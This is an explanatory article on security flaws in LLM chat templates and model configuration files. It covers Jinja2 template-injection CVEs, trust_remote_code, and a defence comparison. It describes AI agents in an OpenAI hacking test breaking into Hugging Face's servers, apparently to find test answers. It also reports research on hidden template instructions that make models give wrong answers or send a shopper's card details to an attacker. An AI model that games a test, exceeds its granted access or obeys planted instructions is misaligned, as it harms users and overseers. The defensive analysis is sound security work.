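A chat program keeps a conversation as a list of messages from the developer, the user and the model, but the model reads one continuous text. Each time someone talks to the model, a chat template joins the messages into that text. It puts a marker before each message to show who wrote it, and ends with the marker that opens the model's reply. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that model families use different markers, and that the wrong ones can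 make replies worse or stop the model from replying. Publishers therefore distribute the template with the model, in a separate settings file or, with GGUF, in the model file's metadata.

Jinja2 is a small programming language, with variables, loops, conditions and reusable blocks. Chat templates use these for tool calls, images and optional reasoning. Unlike the pickle machine, Jinja2 has no instruction for importing Python code, so a template can't just name a function and call it. But it can read an object's attributes, as `loan.title` does, and call the object's methods. Even a Python string has links to its class, and through the class to other parts of the running program. If the engine doesn't restrict this, a template can follow the links to a function that starts other programs.

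A template becomes dangerous when an outsider writes it, or when a program pastes an outsider's words into it before running it. Security researchers call this template injection. The values that fill the template's gaps don't cause this problem. If a book's title contained double braces, Jinja2 would copy them into the reminder as text.

Template injection is, strictly speaking, a separate flaw from insecure deserialization. The program correctly reads the file as ordinary text, and the harm comes when it later runs that text as a template. MITRE has a separate entry for flaws in the handling of template engines, CWE-1336, under which CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 410 vulnerabilities in September 2026. Official records classify the LangChain and SGLang flaws below as code injection, a broader type, so they do not add to the counts for CWE-502. In both template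 injection and insecure deserialization, however, a program treats a file as data and then executes part of it.

### Flaws in LangChain, llama-cpp-python, SGLang and vLLM

| Flaw | Affected versions | What the attacker supplied | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-36281 | LangChain before 0.0.312 | A prompt file | Running code |
| CVE-2024-34359 | llama-cpp-python from 0.2.30 to before 0.2.72 | A GGUF model | Running code |
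| CVE-2025-61620 | vLLM before 0.11.0 | A template in a request | Stalling the server |
| CVE-2025-62426 | vLLM before 0.11.1 | Template settings in a request | Stalling the server |
| CVE-2026-5760 | SGLang, with a public demonstration on 0.5.9 | A GGUF model | Running code |

LangChain could load a prompt from a JSON file, and one field in the file determined which template engine to use. A file could select Jinja2 and supply its own template, which LangChain then ran. Miggo's *CVE-2023-36281* traces the flaw to the lack of any check on that field. The JSON held only text, but a programmer who had chosen it over pickle for safety would have been no safer. The fix makes the prompt-file loader refuse Jinja2, and LangChain also added warnings about such templates. LangChain's newer loader for saved objects did not block Jinja2 until more than two years later.

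llama-cpp-python lets Python programs use llama.cpp. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-34359 Detail*, the part of the library that opens a GGUF model also takes the chat template from the file's metadata and passes it to a Jinja2 formatter. The formatter used the ordinary engine instead of Jinja2's sandbox, a mode that refuses risky operations. Version 0.2.72 switched to the sandbox. The GGUF reader itself ran nothing from the file, but the Python library around it did.

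Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-34359 llama-cpp-python* rates the flaw as critical and gives a 59% chance that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days, higher than for 98% of vulnerabilities. The estimate comes from a statistical model that many security teams use. The model bases its prediction on features of the flaw, so the estimate is weak evidence of how many people have loaded a malicious GGUF file.

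Nearly two years later, the same problem appeared in one part of SGLang, its reranking feature, which sorts documents by how relevant they are to a question. The feature applied the model's chat template with the ordinary Jinja2 engine. CERT/CC published the flaw on 20 April 2026, crediting Stuart Beck. An attacker could publish a GGUF model with a harmful template, and the template's code would run once someone had loaded the model in SGLang and a reranking request arrived. SGLang's maintainers did not reply to CERT/CC, which had no patch to offer and advised using Jinja2's sandbox. Hugging Face's Transformers library already ran chat templates in that sandbox.

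INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) gives the SGLang flaw a severity of 9.8, the same score OSV's *CVE-2023-36281* (2023) gives the LangChain one. Both scores are probably a little high, because they are based on an attack that needs no action from anyone on the victim's side, and in both cases someone first has to load the attacker's file.

LiteLLM, which gives programs a single way to call many model providers, ran chat templates from a model's settings file without a safeguard. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53472 · Pypi · Litellm* (2026) dates from June 2026, but the flaw is probably about two years older.

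vLLM's flaws show that a template can do damage without reaching any Python function. vLLM accepted chat templates from users as part of a request. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026) describes how a user could send one that exhausted the server's resources, with a severity of 6.5. Any language with loops allows this, and Jinja2's sandbox doesn't limit how long a template runs. vLLM now ignores templates in requests unless the operator chooses to trust them.

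The other vLLM flaw involved the extra settings that a user may pass to a template. vLLM mixed these with the options of its own function for applying templates, so a user could override an option meant only for vLLM and make the server stall. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026) suggests keeping the user's settings separate until vLLM has worked out which ones the template uses.

### Settings that name code

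A model's configuration file can cause code to run even without a template. New kinds of model often need code that Transformers doesn't include, so a repository may supply its own Python files and specify in `config.json` which classes Transformers should load from them. Transformers runs these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`.

The fake Llama model of 24 November 2026, which stole passwords and keys, used this entry. According to ThreatRoundup, the code ran before the program had read any weights. The format of the weights therefore made no difference.

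Having to set the option is a safeguard because a user who never sets it never runs the files. It is weaker for people who load many new models, because they set it often. Such safeguards can also fail. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in a similar safeguard in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. Despite the safeguard, the flaws let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

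### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers by uploading a dataset. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, and they were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets. A dataset can include a configuration that tells the loader how to read its files. One of the agents' uploads had a Jinja2 template in its configuration, and the loader ran the template in a way that let it execute any code. This gave the agents control of a machine inside Hugging Face's network.

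Hugging Face's accounts agree on the template but differ on the second weakness. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described two ways of running code, the template and a "remote-code dataset loader". That wording suggests that the dataset included its own loading program, much like a model that needs `trust_remote_code`. Early commentary, such as SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, repeated this description.

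Eleven days later, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) described the second weakness as a way of reading files, in a passage Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. An HDF5 file can name another file that holds part of its data, and a program reading the first file then opens the second too. The agents' dataset named files on Hugging Face's machine, and the loader returned their contents. The agents got passwords, access tokens and the source code of the program processing their dataset. The security firm Elastic also treats the later account as a clarification, with the file reading first and the template second.

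The later version is more likely to be right, because it came after Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. It also makes the attack easier to follow. Reading the source code would have shown the agents how the loader handled configurations, and so perhaps where a template would run. An HDF5 file that names another file resembles a type tag, because the file's author chooses what the loader opens. Restricting which classes the loader accepts would not have helped, because no class was involved.

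The agents used the first machine to collect further credentials and move into several internal clusters. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to relate to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets.

Hugging Face closed both entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines, and replaced the credentials the agents had reached, along with others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes. Forkast adds that the company cut off its processing jobs from the cloud service that hands out machine credentials, and gave each cluster its own credentials for an internal connection that had worked across clusters. Most of these changes limit what an intruder can do after getting in. In a passage that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline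 of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company called the weaknesses familiar and listed unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud credentials, overly broad access and passwords that stayed valid too long.

### Hidden instructions in a chat template

A chat template can also cause harm through its normal function of supplying text to a model. Fogel and colleagues changed the templates in GGUF models to insert an instruction before the developer's system message whenever the user's latest message contained a certain ordinary phrase. Without the phrase, the template produced exactly the same text as the original. The change took fewer than ten lines and did not alter the model's weights.

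The researchers tested 18 models from seven families under all four combinations of the original or changed template, with or without the phrase. In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions.

| | Original template | Changed template |
|---|---|---|
| Without the phrase | 90% correct | About the same |
| With the phrase | About the same | 15% correct |

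The wrong answers were fluent. Asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model that had correctly answered "the priesthood" now answered "medicine". In a second experiment, the instruction told models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. They did so about 90% of the time when told to show the address openly and 81% when told to hide it in the reply's formatting. No model produced the address under the other three conditions. Results were nearly the same across four programs for running models, including llama.cpp and vLLM, because each applied the template before doing anything else.

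A changed template can make an agent take harmful actions as well as give wrong answers. The researchers had a shopping agent buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials with a changed template that a payment form triggered, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a standard test of whether outsiders can hijack an agent, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% of runs with one small model, 69% with another and 19% with a third, Qwen3-8B. The researchers attribute the lower figure to Qwen3-8B often using up its allowance on long reasoning before it acted, not to resistance. This is plausible but rests on reading one model's logs.

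Common defences against prompt injection had little effect because they inspect text from users, web pages or tools, and the attack's text came from the template. On a second test, one defence lowered the attack's success rate against one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

*BadTemplate* (2026) describes much the same attack, with the hidden text placed before either the user's message or the system message. It too stresses that the user doesn't see the program apply the template.

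Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the changed files. Fogel and colleagues point out that the files contained no code for a scanner to find, only the conditions and text that every chat template has. Software with the fix for CVE-2024-34359 is just as exposed, because the sandbox permits those conditions and text. The idea has also appeared outside research. Three of the malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found in November 2026 also carried hidden instructions for AI agents.

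GGUF users are more exposed than most because model developers typically publish full-size weights, and volunteers convert them to GGUF. Users therefore have to trust both the company that trained the model and the person who converted it. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Against code that reaches Python | Against endless loops | Against hidden instructions |
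|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed engine | Strong, apart from flaws in the sandbox | None | None |
| Template without logic | Strong if gaps accept only plain values | Strong | Partial |
| Fixed list of templates | Strong if someone has checked the list | Strong if someone has checked the list | Strong if someone has checked the list |
| Separate process for rendering | Limits the damage | Strong with a time limit | None |

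Jinja2's sandbox checks a template's every function call and every access to part of an object. It blocks some Python internals, including names that begin with an underscore, which Python uses for internal links between objects and classes. A stricter version, which CERT/CC recommended for SGLang, also stops templates from changing lists and dictionaries. Developers can switch to it by changing one line, and nearly all legitimate templates keep working.

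But the sandbox permits anything its rules don't mark as dangerous, so in practice it is closer to a denylist than an allowlist. If the library's program passes `Loan` objects with a `delete` method to a sandboxed template, the template can delete loans. Programmers can avoid this by passing only text and numbers. The sandbox has also had security flaws, which Jinja2's developers fixed in 2016, 2019, December 2024 and March 2025. Each was a new way to reach Python's text-formatting function, which can fetch parts of objects without the sandbox's checks. Anyone who runs strangers' templates therefore has to keep Jinja2 up to date, including the copies inside other products.

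A template without logic contains only text and gaps to fill, which is enough for most prompts, including a simple reminder about one loan. The engine must still restrict the gaps to plain values. In November 2025 LangChain fixed a flaw, CVE-2025-65106, in which gaps in its simpler template formats gave access to the internals of an object. Chat templates lose more without logic, because a model that calls tools needs loops and conditions. Some programs for running models use a JSON description of the markers instead, according to Fogel and colleagues. A template without logic can still contain a hidden instruction, but the instruction would appear in every conversation, so people are more likely to notice it.

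With a fixed list, the program uses only templates that its own developers have written or reviewed, and the model file can at most select one. llama.cpp originally worked this way. It compared the file's template with a set of known templates and applied its own built-in version instead of running the file's. However, this approach requires an update for each new kind of model, and llama.cpp later added a way to run templates from files.

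A shared list might still be practical, because Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates in those 1.8 million GGUF files, an average of about 575 files per template. A program could compare a downloaded template with the one that the model's original developer published and warn about any difference. Of the defences discussed here, only this one would reliably catch hidden instructions. However, it would also flag the corrections that volunteers often make to templates, and somebody would first have to review thousands of templates.

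Rendering templates in a separate process can limit the damage if a template breaks out of its sandbox. The process needs only the template and the values to fill in, and it returns text, so it can run without a network connection, passwords or access to other files. The main program can also stop it if it takes too long. Using a separate process adds work to every request, which matters more for a busy model server than for a program that processes uploads. Rapid7 similarly recommends giving machines that handle uploaded datasets few privileges and no broad cloud credentials. Hugging Face's dataset worker had secrets in its environment when it opened the agents' upload.
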